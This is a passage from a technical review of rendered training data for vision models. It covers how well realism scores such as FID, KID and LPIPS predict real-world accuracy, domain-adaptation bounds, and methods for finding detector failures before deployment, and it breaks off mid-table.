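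Adding a small number of real photographs to rendered training data can greatly improve performance. Rüter reviews a study of drone detection in which renders plus 1% of the available real images gave about the same performance as all the real images. In another study, on labelling street scenes, renders plus a third of the real images matched the full real set. The best way to combine renders and real images varies. One study got its best results with only 20% synthetic images and found that too many renders reduced performance. Another found that fine-tuning worked better than mixing. Pretraining on renders also seems to help less as the number of real images grows.

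In *The Effects of using created Synthetic images in Computer Vision training*, Smutny and Jones (2025) trained a large network, VGG16, and a small one, MobileNetV3-Small, to tell cats from dogs and good welds from defective ones, adding real images to the training data in steps. The table shows accuracy on real images, and its middle column gives the best result with any number of real images added to the training data.

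| Task and network | Renders only | Renders and photographs | Photographs only |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cats and dogs, VGG16 | 96.4% | 96.5% | 96.4% |
| Cats and dogs, MobileNetV3 | 64.1% | 89.1% | 91.9% |
| Welds, VGG16 | 61.4% | 85.0% | 82.1% |
| Welds, MobileNetV3 | 40.2% | 81.4% | 83.9% |

Smutny and Jones report that adding less than 10% real images halved the error rate, and that most of the improvement came from the first 300 or so. This can't apply to VGG16 on cats and dogs, where there was almost nothing to gain, probably because the network had already learned what these animals look like in pretraining. About 70% of the weld images show defects, so always answering "defect" should score higher than either network trained on renders alone. Part of the gain from the first real images may therefore come from correcting a badly skewed classifier. In the reverse experiment, adding renders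 to a fixed set of real images had no consistent effect on accuracy.

A few photographs can affect training as much as many renders. Suppose a training set has 9,900 renders and 100 photographs, and the network has learned a shortcut that works only on the renders, so its average loss is 0.01 on renders and 1.0 on photographs. The renders then contribute 9,900 × 0.01 = 99 to the total loss, and the photographs contribute 100 × 1.0 = 100. The photographs are 1% of the set but account for about half of the loss, so training puts a lot of weight on correcting the network's errors on them. The network could also reduce this loss by memorising the 100 photographs, which would not help it on new ones.

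Hofmeijer and colleagues likewise suggest that real images correct shortcuts. They add that this may require changes only in the network's later layers, citing Ljungqvist, Nordander and colleagues (2023), in *Object Detector Differences when using Synthetic and Real Training Data*. Ljungqvist and colleagues trained one YOLOv3 detector on real driving photographs and another on GTA images, then compared the two layer by layer. Their measure was centred kernel alignment:

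CKA(X, Y) = ‖YᵀX‖² / (‖XᵀX‖ ‖YᵀY‖)

X and Y hold the outputs of the same layer in the two networks for the same images, and ‖·‖ is the square root of the sum of the squared entries. A value of 1 means the outputs are the same apart from rotation and overall scale. The early layers, which respond to simple patterns such as edges, were the most similar. The detection head, which combines features into boxes and classes, differed the most.

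Ljungqvist and colleagues froze the backbone of a third detector, so only the head learned from the game images. This made no major difference to performance or similarity. If the early features are already adequate, a few photographs may be enough to change how the head combines them, whereas relearning the features would take far more data.

The evidence for this explanation is indirect. Every backbone started from the same weights, pretrained on photographs, while the heads started from random weights and training had to change them much more. The early layers might therefore have stayed similar whatever the training images were. Ljungqvist and colleagues also had to shrink the images to 32 × 32 pixels for the comparison, from the 416 × 416 used in training. They did not add real images to the GTA detector's training data, which would have tested the explanation directly. Hofmeijer and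 colleagues still regard why a few photographs have such a large effect as an open question. Other possible causes include inaccurate simulation of the sensor or scene.

Earlier studies also disagree about freezing the backbone. Ljungqvist and colleagues cite one that used rendered toys on real backgrounds and got better results with a frozen backbone. Tremblay and colleagues got better results by training the backbone on their randomised car images, and suggested that their dataset was large and varied enough to improve the backbone. Freezing is probably safer when the renders are few or uniform.

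### Large pretrained models and rendering quality

Vision-language models, which answer questions about images in words, learn from far larger and more varied image collections than the networks above, so they might be less sensitive to rendering quality. *ENACT* (Wang, Huang and colleagues, 2025) tested this with images from a household robot simulator. A model had to put shuffled pictures of a task in the order that matched a list of actions, or put shuffled actions in the order that matched the pictures.

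Wang and colleagues tested GPT-5 mini on the same kinds of scene in four versions: standard ray tracing, ray tracing without reflections and some other effects, more accurate path tracing, and images that an AI image editor had restyled to look real. The model's performance on the other three versions did not differ significantly from its performance on standard ray tracing, and the same was true of InternVL3.5, a large open-weight model. With only 50 questions for each task and sequence length, the test could have missed a small effect, but it did detect that GPT-5 mini performed significantly worse with a much wider field of view or a fisheye lens.

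InternVL3.5 also performed about as well on real videos from a kitchen, a dinner table and a workspace as it had in the simulator. When ordering the pictures, it placed 80% of steps correctly in the shortest real sequences and 76% in the shortest simulated ones. In the longest sequences, the figure was about 25% for both. Wang and colleagues conclude that multi-step reasoning, rather than image realism, limits these models. The result may not carry over to tasks that depend on fine visual detail, such as finding a distant pedestrian. It also doesn't show how training on renders would affect the models, since the study used renders only for testing.

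*Do Vision-Language Models See Urban Scenes as People Do?* (Mushkani, 2025) compared seven models' descriptions of 50 photographs of Montreal and 50 synthetic street scenes with those of local residents. The models agreed with residents slightly less often on the synthetic scenes. But these scenes came from Stable Diffusion XL, an image generator rather than a renderer, and showed different places from the photographs, some with idealised plazas and unusually many seats. The difference in agreement could therefore come from content as easily as from appearance.

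## Whether realism scores predict real-world failure

The most reliable way to judge a set of renders is to train a network on it and test the network on labelled photographs from the place where it will operate. Developers often lack those labels, or want an answer before they pay for rendering and training, so they may score the realism of the images instead. For safety purposes, such a score is useful only if it gets worse when the trained network would fail.

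### Human ratings and paired measures

The most direct way to measure photorealism is to ask people. In a typical test, viewers see two versions of a scene side by side and pick the more realistic one. These tests are slow and can't detect differences that viewers don't notice.

Paired measures compare a render with a photograph of the same scene. SSIM, the structural similarity index, does this in small windows. Without two small constants that prevent division by zero, its formula is

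SSIM = [2μ₁μ₂ / (μ₁² + μ₂²)] × [2σ₁₂ / (σ₁² + σ₂²)]

where μ₁ and μ₂ are the mean brightness of the two windows, σ₁² and σ₂² are their variances, and σ₁₂ is their covariance. Identical windows score 1. If a picket fence in the render is half a picket spacing out of place, bright pixels line up with dark ones. The covariance and the score turn negative, although a person sees the same fence.

LPIPS compares network features instead of pixels and weights them to match human judgements of similarity. Lower values mean a closer match. Both measures work for a digital twin but not for an invented street.

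SSIM and LPIPS can rank the same images differently. Radoynova, Pantze and colleagues (2026), in *Metric-Guided Synthetic Image Data Rendering for Deep Learning compatible with Agentic AI*, rendered copies of a laboratory photograph at what they judged to be high, medium and low realism. SSIM was highest for the medium copy (0.797), followed by the high (0.781) and low (0.773) copies. LPIPS, where a lower score means greater similarity, ranked the copies as intended, but the scores for the high (0.339) and medium (0.343) copies were almost tied, with the low copy at 0.431.

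### Distances between sets of images

FID, KID and CMMD compare a whole set of renders with a whole set of photographs, so the scenes don't have to match. A pretrained network first turns every image into a list of numbers, its features. The Fréchet Inception Distance (FID) uses the Inception network, fits a Gaussian distribution to the features of each set, and calculates

FID = ‖μ₁ − μ₂‖² + Tr(Σ₁ + Σ₂ − 2(Σ₁Σ₂)^½)

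Here μ₁ and μ₂ are the mean features of the two sets, Σ₁ and Σ₂ are their covariance matrices, and Tr is the sum of a matrix's diagonal entries. With one feature, the formula simplifies to (μ₁ − μ₂)² + (σ₁ − σ₂)². If the renders have mean 0 and standard deviation 1, and the photographs have mean 1 and standard deviation 2, the distance is 1 + 1 = 2.

The Kernel Inception Distance (KID) uses the same network but no Gaussian. It calculates the squared maximum mean discrepancy,

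MMD² = 𝔼[k(x, x′)] + 𝔼[k(y, y′)] − 2𝔼[k(x, y)]

where x and x′ are features of two random renders, y and y′ are features of two random photographs, and the kernel k measures how similar two images are. The distance is large when images resemble others from their own set more than images from the other set. KID normally uses a cubic polynomial as its kernel. CMMD takes its features from CLIP, which learned from captioned photographs, and uses a Gaussian kernel.

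These choices affect what a score can detect. Suppose a feature is −1 or +1 with equal frequency in the renders, but follows a normal distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation 1 in the photographs. FID is 0 because the means and standard deviations match. KID is also 0 because its cubic kernel compares only the averages of the feature, its square and its cube, which all match. A Gaussian kernel does detect the difference.

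FID also depends on the number of images. Two small samples from the same source have slightly different means by chance, and FID squares this difference, so it always adds to the distance. *REGEN* and *Automated Annotation-Free Synthetic Data Generation for Underwater Litter Detection* (2026) both describe KID as more reliable for small samples. Radoynova and colleagues also calculated FID for their three copies, using six patches per image. FID ranked the copies as intended, but six patches are far too few to estimate a covariance matrix for Inception's 2,048 features.

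### The Ben-David bound

A distance between renders and photographs would be much more useful if it limited how badly a network could do on real images. Ben-David, Blitzer and colleagues (2009), in *A theory of learning from different domains*, proved a bound of this kind for tasks with two possible answers, such as "pedestrian" or "no pedestrian". Leaving out sampling error, it is

ε_real(h) ≤ ε_syn(h) + ½ d + λ

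- ε_real(h) is the share of real images that the model h gets wrong.
- ε_syn(h) is the share of synthetic images that it gets wrong, which held-out renders can estimate.
- d is the divergence. Any two models that the developer could have trained will disagree on some share of the renders and some share of the photographs. The divergence is twice the largest difference between these shares for any pair of models, so it lies between 0 and 2.
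- λ is the error of the best joint model, the one with the lowest sum of synthetic and real error. The term is that sum.

The proof compares h with the best joint model, h*. On real images, h can be wrong only where h* is wrong or where the two disagree. Their disagreement rate is at most ½d higher on real images than on renders. On renders, they can disagree only where one of them is wrong. Adding these limits gives the bound.

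Suppose a model gets 2% of renders wrong, λ is 3%, and the pair of models whose disagreement rate differs most between renders and photographs disagrees on 5% of renders and 35% of photographs. Half the divergence is then 30%, and the bound is 2% + 30% + 3% = 35%. The model's true error on real images might be only 4%.

For neural networks, the bound is usually much looser than that. A network can often learn to tell renders from photographs almost perfectly, since a single measure of noise was enough to separate Virtual KITTI from KITTI. If it outputs "yes" for photographs and "no" for renders, it will disagree with a network that always outputs "no" on nearly all photographs and almost no renders, so half the divergence is close to 1. The bound is then about 100%, however well the developer's own model works.

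λ causes a different problem, because estimating it takes labelled real images. Ben-David and colleagues point out that anyone with enough of these would not need to adapt a model from another source. λ matters even when the images match perfectly. If the renderer's labels count a cyclist as a pedestrian and the real test labels do not, no model can satisfy both. *A survey on domain adaptation theory* (2020) likewise notes that reducing the divergence to zero may not be enough.

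The full bound also has a term for sampling error, because the developer has to estimate the divergence from a limited number of images:

4 √((2D log(2m) + log(2/δ)) / m)

Here m is the number of unlabelled images from each source, δ is the accepted chance that the bound is wrong, and D is the VC dimension, which measures how flexible the class of models is. With D at one million, m at 100,000 and δ at 0.05, this term alone is about 62, well above the maximum possible error rate of 1.

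Newer bounds have similar problems. Breitholtz and Johansson (2023), in *Practicality of generalization guarantees for unsupervised domain adaptation with neural networks*, reviewed 25 bounds and found that none of the original papers had calculated its whole bound. They calculated four themselves, for digit recognition and chest X-rays, and all four exceeded 100% error. Some became informative when they used part of the training data to set a starting point for the analysis. But the tightest bound that needed no real labels assumes that every kind of real image can also occur in the training data. They ensured this by mixing the same sources into both sets, but renders and photographs rarely overlap in this way.

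Fréchet Inception Distance (FID) can't replace the divergence in the bound on real-world error. The divergence depends on where the developer's possible models disagree, while FID depends on the mean and covariance of features from a different network, trained for another purpose. The bound adds half the divergence to an error rate. Doing the same with FID would be meaningless, because FID has no upper limit and isn't an error rate.

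A bound that is too loose to be a useful guarantee may still rank training sets correctly. Ben-David and colleagues tested a simplified version of the bound on product reviews, using a classifier to estimate the distance between product types. The values were too high to predict error rates, but error on the target reviews was higher when the product types were further apart.

### Two counterexamples

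The Fréchet distance between renders and photographs can be tiny even when a network trained on the renders misses an entire class. Suppose one feature follows a normal distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation 1 in the renders, which contain no wheelchair users. The feature has the same distribution in the photographs, except that 0.5% of them show a wheelchair user, which raises the feature's mean by 2. Across all the photographs, the feature then has mean 0.01 and standard deviation 1.0099. The Fréchet distance is therefore 0.01² + 0.0099², or about 0.0002, yet a detector trained on these renders could miss every wheelchair user.

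A distance can also be large when the difference doesn't affect the detector. Suppose all the renders have a blue tint that shifts another feature by a full standard deviation but leaves each pixel's brightness unchanged. The distance is 1, about 5,000 times as large as in the first case, but a detector that converts images to greyscale would behave exactly as it would without the tint. Networks trained with strong colour variation may be almost as unaffected.

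*Training-Free Metrics for Synthetic Object Detection Data* (Nam, Yeo and Kim, 2026) reports a similar problem in real aerial photographs. The study compared 20 sets of 10,000 frames with reference images from one dataset. One set came from the same dataset but contained mostly a single class, sequence or range of object sizes. Others came from a different dataset but had a balanced mix. On a scale where 1 is the closest match, the narrow set had an average FID rank of 6.5, while the best of the balanced sets from elsewhere had 12.5. KID also ranked the narrow set as closer. Nam and colleagues assume that the balanced sets would make better training data, which is plausible, but they did not test this by training detectors on these sets.

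### Viewers and detectors in synthetic fog

Mohamed and Huang (2026), in *A Data Efficiency Study of Synthetic Fog for Object Detection*, tested both how realistic people find synthetic fog and how useful it is for training. Their program, Clear2Fog, adds fog to clear photographs with a standard optical formula:

I = J t + A(1 − t), where t = e^(−βd)

J is the colour of a pixel in the clear photograph, d is its distance from the camera, and β sets the density of the fog. As distance increases, the fraction of the surface's light that gets through the fog, t, falls, and the pixel takes on more of the fog's colour, A. Clear2Fog differs mainly in how it estimates d and A from an earlier method, Multifog KITTI, which can leave distant areas clear and give the fog an unnatural tint.

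Mohamed and Huang showed 22 people 20 scenes, each with fog added by both methods at the same density. The participants chose Clear2Fog in 409 of 440 comparisons (93%).

For the detection test, Mohamed and Huang trained Faster R-CNN on KITTI photographs with synthetic fog, then fine-tuned it on real foggy photographs. The scores are mAP on other real foggy photographs, with the standard deviation across runs.

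| Training before fine-tuning | mAP |
|---|---|
| No synthetic fog | 25.5 ± 0.2 |
| Clear2Fog, one density | 25.9 ± 1.1 |
| Clear2Fog, mixed densities | 27.2 ± 1.4 |
| Multifog KITTI method | 27.9 ± 1.1 |

The method that viewers rejected had the highest average, but its lead over Clear2Fog with mixed densities was well within the variation between runs. The test set contained only about 170 photographs, so a small benefit from either method could have gone unnoticed.

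The viewers saw the original Multifog KITTI images. For the detection test, Mohamed and Huang gave both methods the same distance estimates, so the detector's images were slightly different. The test therefore shows only that more natural fog colour brought no measurable benefit, which resembles the second counterexample. It doesn't show whether better distance estimates would help.

Another experiment compared the original Multifog KITTI images with Clear2Fog images made from Waymo, a much larger dataset. After fine-tuning at the default learning rate, Clear2Fog with mixed densities scored 24.9 and Multifog KITTI scored 23.6. At ten times that rate, Multifog KITTI scored higher, at 26.7 to Clear2Fog's 26.1. Which fog images gave better results therefore depended on the learning rate, which no realism score takes into account.

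Without fine-tuning, the preferred fog did not help. A detector trained on clear Waymo photographs scored 6.5 on real fog, compared with 6.3 after training on Clear2Fog images of one density and 5.9 with mixed densities. All three scores are very low, partly because the foggy photographs also came from another region.

These results weaken the case for choosing a realism score because it agrees with human judgement, as Pasios did when using CMMD to evaluate translated game images. If viewers' preferences don't predict detection performance, a score that matches those preferences may not either.

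### Measuring style without content

Yao, Han and colleagues (2025), in *A Style-Based Profiling Framework for Quantifying the Synthetic-to-Real Gap*, tried to measure appearance separately from content. Their score, SEDD, uses an early layer of a network, which responds mostly to colour and texture. For every pair of feature maps i and j in that layer, it multiplies the two values at each position and adds up the products:

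Gᵢⱼ = Σ Fᵢ(p) Fⱼ(p)

The sums no longer depend on where anything is in the image. A small network reduces them to 64 numbers per image, and SEDD measures the distance between two datasets' averages of those numbers. Yao and colleagues trained the system to group real datasets together and keep synthetic ones apart.

On the test images, KITTI scored 0.10, Virtual KITTI 2 scored 0.28 and the older Virtual KITTI scored 0.32, where lower values mean a more realistic style. KITTI scored low partly because its photographs were in the training data, but nuScenes, a real dataset not used in training, also scored low, at 0.14. NIMA, which measures general image quality rather than realism, rated both versions of Virtual KITTI above KITTI's photographs.

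Yao and colleagues write that SEDD aligns with human perception, but they report neither a test with viewers nor the accuracy of a network trained on the images. SEDD's result for CARLA does agree with one accuracy test. Translating CARLA's renders towards Cityscapes lowered SEDD from 0.19 to 0.14, and similar translated renders nearly doubled pixel-labelling performance in an experiment by Pasios and Nikolaidis. However, translation towards KITTI scored worse than translation towards Cityscapes on this version of SEDD, but slightly better on a second version based on MMD. SEDD also ignores content by design, so it can't detect a missing class.

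### Metric-guided rendering

Radoynova and colleagues used realism scores to guide the design of a renderer and then measured real-world accuracy. Their laboratory photographs show six-well plates of cultured cells in which a virus has left small round lesions called plaques. They rendered such plates at three levels of realism, in sets of 100 and 1,000 images, and trained a network to outline the wells and plaques. They measured accuracy as mAP on real photographs at an IoU threshold of 0.5.

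| Training images | Number | FID | Wells | Plaques |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| High realism | 1,000 | 103 | 95.6 | 22.8 |
| High realism | 100 | 108 | 91.7 | 25.9 |
| Medium realism | 1,000 | 146 | 21.2 | 26.3 |
| Medium realism | 100 | 147 | 28.8 | 19.2 |
| Low realism | 1,000 | 192 | 54.1 | 5.7 |
| Low realism | 100 | 197 | 43.6 | 6.9 |
| Photographs | 100 | 0 | 98.2 | 37.4 |

For wells, the most realistic renders were clearly best, but the medium-realism ones did worse than the crudest. For plaques, the crude renders failed, and the large set of medium-realism renders did best, though it had come last for wells. No single score for the images could have ranked the sets correctly for both.

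Radoynova and colleagues looked for an explanation in another measure, which compares how sharply brightness changes across the images. The medium renders did well on plaques, and by this measure they were also closest to the photographs. But the measure doesn't fully explain the plaque results, since the two medium sets had almost the same value and still differed by 7 points.

Replacing 10 of the 100 high-realism renders with photographs lowered FID from 108 to 94 and raised the plaque score from 25.9 to 32.8. Radoynova and colleagues take this as evidence that realism matters more than the number or diversity of images, but it is weak evidence because adding real photographs lowers FID almost automatically and also gives the network real plaques to learn from.

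### Correlations across many datasets

Comparing realism scores with real-world accuracy across more sets of images gives stronger evidence. A rank correlation of 1 means that ranking the sets by score gives the same order as ranking them by the accuracy of the networks trained on them, and 0 means that the two orders are unrelated. A linear correlation also depends on the size of the differences between sets.

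Nam and colleagues used a fine-tuned image generator to make 18 training sets each for COCO and VisDrone, a dataset of drone photographs. The sets for each dataset used the layouts of its real images, so they differed only in appearance. The researchers added two sets of photographs for COCO and one for VisDrone, then trained the same detector from scratch on each set and tested it on photographs.

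In *Auditing Metrics for Synthetic Data Utility* (2026), Bartkowiak, Michels and colleagues collected published results for 21 dataset variants from seven sources. The datasets include street scenes, metal parts, farmland and medical images. They tested twelve scores, including SSIM, LPIPS and FID, on 87,880 pairs of images. LPIPS had the highest correlation with accuracy. The table also includes rank correlations for the six rendered sets from the laboratory study, calculated from the results above.

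| Comparison | Image sets | Score | Correlation with real accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nam, COCO | 20 | FID | 0.91 (rank) |
| Nam, COCO | 20 | KID | 0.89 (rank) |
| Nam, VisDrone | 19 | FID | 0.89 (rank) |
| Nam, VisDrone | 19 | KID | 0.83 (rank) |
| Bartkowiak, all sources | 21 | LPIPS | 0.59 (linear) |
| Bartkowiak, within sources | 20 | LPIPS | 0.35 (linear) |
| Radoynova, wells | 6 | FID | 0.49 (rank) |
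| Radoynova, plaques | 6 | FID | 0.71 (rank) |

The correlations in Nam's study are high, but they may reflect only large differences in quality. Nam and colleagues used three values of the generator's guidance setting, which controls how strictly it follows its instructions. On COCO, the sets gave an mAP of 17.6 to 19.9 at the lowest value, 15.5 to 16.8 at the middle value, and 11.0 to 12.4 at the highest. A score that put these three groups in the right order, with the photographs first, but ordered the sets within each group at random would reach a rank correlation of about 0.92 on average. FID reached 0.91, so the result gives no evidence that FID can rank sets of similar quality.

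The correlation also depends on which network supplies the features. For one version of MMD, the correlation on COCO was 0.92 with CLIP features and 0.56 with features from DINOv2, another pretrained network. On VisDrone, the correlation was higher with DINOv2 (0.95) than with CLIP (0.85), so a developer without real test results wouldn't know which network to choose.

Nam and colleagues propose a score that compares only images with similar numbers and sizes of objects, and adds a penalty when the two image sets differ in their mix of object numbers and sizes. The best versions of the score reached correlations with detector results of 0.98 on COCO and 0.96 on VisDrone. However, the best version was different for each dataset, and Nam and colleagues identified it using the same detector results that the score was supposed to predict.

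The correlations in Bartkowiak's study are more uncertain than one would expect from the number of image pairs, because only the 21 variants count as separate observations. A rough 95% interval for the correlation of 0.59 runs from 0.2 to 0.8. The interval for the within-source correlation runs from about −0.1 to 0.7, so there may be no relationship within sources. Six of the variants measure transfer from photographs to renders, but a developer training on renders needs to know about transfer in the other direction. The correlations across all sources combine detection, pixel-labelling and pose scores, which are not on the same scale.

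Removing one source, the metal parts, lowered the correlation for LPIPS from 0.59 to 0.27. Bartkowiak and colleagues found that measures of appearance tended to work better when lighting or texture differed, while measures of matching geometry tended to work better when viewpoint or object placement differed. A formula combining both kinds reached a correlation of 0.83 on the data used to fit it. When they fitted it on some sources and tested it on the others, the correlation was negative in 19% of cases.

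*SDQM* (2025) presents another fitted score, for object detection. On pairs of datasets held back from fitting, the score had a linear correlation of 0.87 with mAP but a rank correlation of only 0.68. It may be better at separating very good datasets from very bad ones than at ordering those in between.

Synthetic images used for testing show a similar pattern. *Benchmarking Face Recognition without Real Faces* (2026) tested whether synthetic faces rank 24 recognition models in the same order as real faces do. Sets with an extremely high FID reproduced the real-face ranking poorly, but among the best sets, FID did not predict which would reproduce it most accurately.

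### What a realism score can be used for

Distances between image sets are useful as a coarse filter for ranking versions of one dataset. They work best when the scenes, labels and network stay the same and the versions clearly differ in quality. A developer can use them to discard the worst versions, but should choose between the rest by training on each and testing on real images. Training need not take long. In Nam's study, it took an average of 1.3 hours per set for a detector, compared with 13 minutes for the proposed score. If the versions differ in content, the developer should also compare the number, size and type of objects.

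Realism scores can't currently predict average accuracy on real images. In the laboratory study, sets with an FID of about 146 gave a well score of 21 to 29, while sets with an FID above 190 gave 44 to 54, even though a lower FID means the images are closer to real ones. Realism scores also don't account for the network, and Rüter's networks performed very differently on real photographs after training on the same renders. A formula fitted to many earlier results might predict accuracy for a narrow task, but it would need to be rechecked whenever the task or network changed.

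There is no evidence that these scores can predict which inputs will fail. FID, KID and CMMD give one number for a whole set of images. LPIPS and SSIM give a value for each image pair, but Bartkowiak and colleagues averaged them before comparing them with accuracy. Scoring individual images by their distance from the training set would not solve the basic problem, because a harmless colour cast can still move an image further from that set than a wheelchair does. Measures based on the detector's outputs or internal activations are more promising because they can reflect the features the model uses.

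## Finding failures before deployment

A developer has to test the trained network itself, because realism scores can't show which inputs it will fail on. The best test uses labelled real footage from the place where the system will work, but labels are expensive, and the most dangerous situations are often too rare to film. Developers therefore also compare real scenes with rendered copies, estimate accuracy from unlabelled footage and build test scenes in a simulator.

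### Splitting a real test set by condition

A held-out test set contains real images that played no part in training, in choosing the network or in deciding when to stop training. The developer runs the detector at the confidence cut-off that the deployed system will use, then counts the misses and false alarms separately for each condition that might matter, such as night, rain, distance and rare objects. Suppose a test on 10,000 pedestrians gives these invented results:

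| Group | Pedestrians | Missed | Miss rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| On foot, dry day | 8,000 | 80 | 1% |
| On foot, dry night | 1,400 | 70 | 5% |
| On foot, rain | 550 | 22 | 4% |
| Wheelchair users | 50 | 20 | 40% |
| All | 10,000 | 192 | 1.9% |

The detector finds 98% of all pedestrians but only 60% of wheelchair users. Splitting the results by one condition at a time can still hide a failure that occurs when two conditions combine. Suppose that at night the detector misses 60 of the 200 pedestrians more than 50 metres away, or 30%, and 10 of the 1,200 who are closer. If it also misses 20 of 2,000 distant pedestrians by day, its miss rate is 5% at night and 3.6% at a distance, and neither figure looks alarming.

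Distances between image sets, such as FID, can't replace this count. When Nam and colleagues removed the labels of the 20 rarest classes from a synthetic training set, the detector's mAP fell from 32.5 to 23.6, but FID stayed at 11.81 because the images had not changed.

One simple split is to test on a second real location. *Sim-to-Real Fruit Detection Using Synthetic Data* (2026) reports results on one real test set that matched the intended setting and another with different objects and backgrounds. On the second set, detectors trained only on renders missed fruit and placed boxes less accurately, while detectors trained on both renders and photographs performed better.

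### How many cases are enough

A group with no misses may simply be too small to contain one. If the true miss rate is p, the chance of seeing no misses in n independent cases is (1 − p)ⁿ. The highest miss rate that is still compatible with the result at 95% confidence makes this chance 5%:

(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05, so n ln(1 − p) = ln 0.05 ≈ −3

For small p, ln(1 − p) is close to −p, which gives p ≈ 3/n. If the detector had found all 50 wheelchair users, its true miss rate could still be about 6%. To show that it misses fewer than one in 10,000, the developer would have to test it on about 30,000 wheelchair users without a miss. If one pedestrian in 200 uses a wheelchair, that would require filming about six million pedestrians.

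A single miss raises the bound from 3/n to about 4.7/n, so the developer would need 47,000 cases. Testing many groups also takes more data. If a developer checks 20 groups at 95% confidence each, and the true miss rate in every group is exactly at the limit, there is a 64% chance that at least one group passes by luck. Keeping that chance below 5% across all 20 groups raises the bound from 3/n to about 6/n, which means twice as many cases per group.

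Neighbouring video frames do not count as independent cases. A camera that records 30 frames a second and sees a pedestrian for 10 seconds collects 300 images of the same person in the same coat under the same street lamp. If the detector finds the person in one frame, it will probably do so in the next. A common approximation for the effective number of cases is

n_eff = n / (1 + (m − 1)ρ)

where m is the number of frames per pedestrian and ρ is the correlation between results on frames of the same pedestrian. With 30,000 frames, 300 frames per pedestrian and a correlation of 0.5, the effective number is about 200. The bound is then 1.5%, not 0.01%. Even different pedestrians are not fully independent if they all crossed the same junction on the same wet evening, so a test set needs many places and days as well as many people.

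The rule also assumes that the developer tests only once. If the developer retrains a failed detector until it passes on the same images, the final pass is weak evidence of how it will perform on new ones. The developer needs a fresh test set after each round of retraining, or at least after the last one.

### Comparing a real scene with its rendered copy

Paired testing shows whether a detector behaves the same way on a render as on a photograph of the same scene. Chen and Negrut (2024), in *Instance Performance Difference*, compare the results object by object. They used a rock detector and photographs of a mock lunar landscape from a NASA dataset, and proceeded as follows:

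1. They rendered a copy of each photographed scene. People drew boxes around the rocks in the photographs, and software generated the boxes for the renders.
2. They matched each rock in a photograph with its rendered counterpart. The boxes rarely lined up, because the camera positions differed slightly and some real rocks lay hidden in shadow. An algorithm therefore tried many ways of mapping one set of box centres onto the other and kept the closest fit.
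3. They ran the same detector on both images.
4. For each rock, they took the predicted box that best overlapped the true box and recorded its IoU.
5. They averaged the absolute differences over all N pairs:

IPD = (1/N) Σ |IoU_real,i − IoU_render,i|

Comparing averages could miss errors that the instance performance difference detects. Suppose the detector's IoU is 0.9 for one rock and 0.1 for another in the photograph, but 0.1 and 0.9 in the render. The mean is 0.5 in both images, but the IoU for each rock differs by 0.8, so the instance performance difference is 0.8.

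Chen and Negrut compared two models of how the ground reflects light. Principled is a general-purpose model, and Hapke is used by planetary scientists for the Moon. Lower values mean the detector behaved more similarly on the two kinds of image.

| Detector trained on | Photographs vs Principled | Photographs vs Hapke | Principled vs Hapke |
|---|---|---|---|
| Photographs | 0.226 | 0.315 | – |
| Principled renders | 0.381 | – | 0.051 |
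| Hapke renders | – | 0.464 | 0.026 |

With the detector trained on photographs, the general-purpose model came closer to reality than the specialised one, but a difference of 0.226 is still large for a score between 0 and 1. How much of this difference comes from rendering is unclear, because Chen and Negrut did not measure how much the IoU changes between two photographs of the same rocks taken from slightly different positions.

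That variation can be considerable. *A performance contextualization approach to validating camera models for robot simulation* (Elmquist, Serban and Negrut, 2022) rendered the same scenes twice, moving the camera about a centimetre and rotating it about a degree between versions. Although the images were almost identical, comparing the two versions object by object gave a clearly larger difference than comparing the overall spread of results.

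### Comparing scenes without exact copies

Elmquist and colleagues therefore developed a method that compares groups of similar objects and doesn't need exact copies. Their objects were small red and green traffic cones in a laboratory and a hallway. For each cone, the method uses only the labels in the surrounding patch of 120 by 120 pixels. It then groups all real and simulated cones whose label patches overlap with that cone's by at least 80%. The cones in each group have similar sizes and neighbours, but their lighting and texture can differ.

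The method next uses the Wasserstein distance to compare the detector's IoU values on the real and simulated cones in each collection. For two sets of values of equal size, this is the average difference after sorting both. If the real values are 0, 0.8 and 0.9 and the simulated ones are 0.7, 0.8 and 0.9, the distance is 0.7/3, or about 0.23. The final score averages these distances over all the cones that have a counterpart.

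Some cones have no counterpart, and the method reports their share separately. If most real cones lack a simulated counterpart, the simulation leaves out much of what the camera will see, and a small distance for the remaining cones means little. Between the simulated hallway and either version of the laboratory, fewer than 20% of the green cones had a counterpart. The method can therefore also find content gaps, but only those that show up in the labels. If wheelchair users are labeled as pedestrians, a patch showing a wheelchair user can match a patch showing someone on foot.

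A detector trained on photographs behaved almost identically on real and simulated images of the laboratory, but one trained on simulated images behaved very differently on the two. The simulation-trained detector also gave similar results in both simulated environments but varied more between the real ones, so its consistency in simulation did not predict how it would perform when the real environment changed.

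### Estimating accuracy without labels

A test fleet can cheaply record thousands of hours of unlabelled footage. *Are Labels Always Necessary for Classifier Accuracy Evaluation?* (2020) presents an early attempt to estimate a classifier's accuracy on unlabelled images. Most later methods rely on the classifier's own outputs.

One common method uses a confidence threshold to estimate a network's accuracy on unlabelled photographs. Suppose the network classifies 900 of 1,000 held-out renders correctly. The developer sets the threshold so that 900 of the renders exceed it, then applies it to 1,000 photographs. If 820 exceed it, the estimated accuracy is 82%. This assumes that confidence is related to correctness in the same way on photographs as on renders. If the network labels photographed wheelchairs as bicycles with confidence above the threshold, the method counts these errors as correct.

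Another method trains several networks and estimates their error rate from how often they disagree. Suppose two networks each get 10% of the images wrong in a task with two possible answers. If their errors are independent, they disagree on 2 × 0.1 × 0.9 = 18% of the images, and a developer can calculate the 10% error rate from that figure. If half of each network's errors are shared, they disagree on only 10%, and the same calculation gives an error rate of 5.3%. If all the errors are shared, the networks never disagree and the estimated error rate is zero.

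More refined versions measure how agreement changes between familiar and unfamiliar images, but these can also fail when all the networks share confident errors. Networks trained on the same renders are likely to share errors, since none was trained on what the renders leave out. Even systems from different developers can share errors. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) found that, on one set of benchmarks, two language models gave the same wrong answer about 60% of the time when both were wrong.

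A developer can check for shared errors on a small labelled set. *Do Machines Fail Like Humans?* (2026) uses a measure called misclassification agreement, which looks only at images that both systems get wrong:

κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

If two networks give the same wrong answer on 60 of 100 such images, and chance would produce 25, κ is 0.35/0.75, or 0.47. A value well above zero is a reason not to treat the networks' agreement as evidence that they are correct.

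*ODP-Bench* (Yu, Li and colleagues, 2025) compared ten methods for estimating a model's accuracy without labels, using 1,444 trained models and 29 test sets. The table gives the rank correlation between estimated and true accuracy across the models, which measures how well each method ranked the models but not how close its estimates were to their true accuracy.

| Test images | What changed from training | Confidence threshold | Agreement |
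|---|---|---|---|
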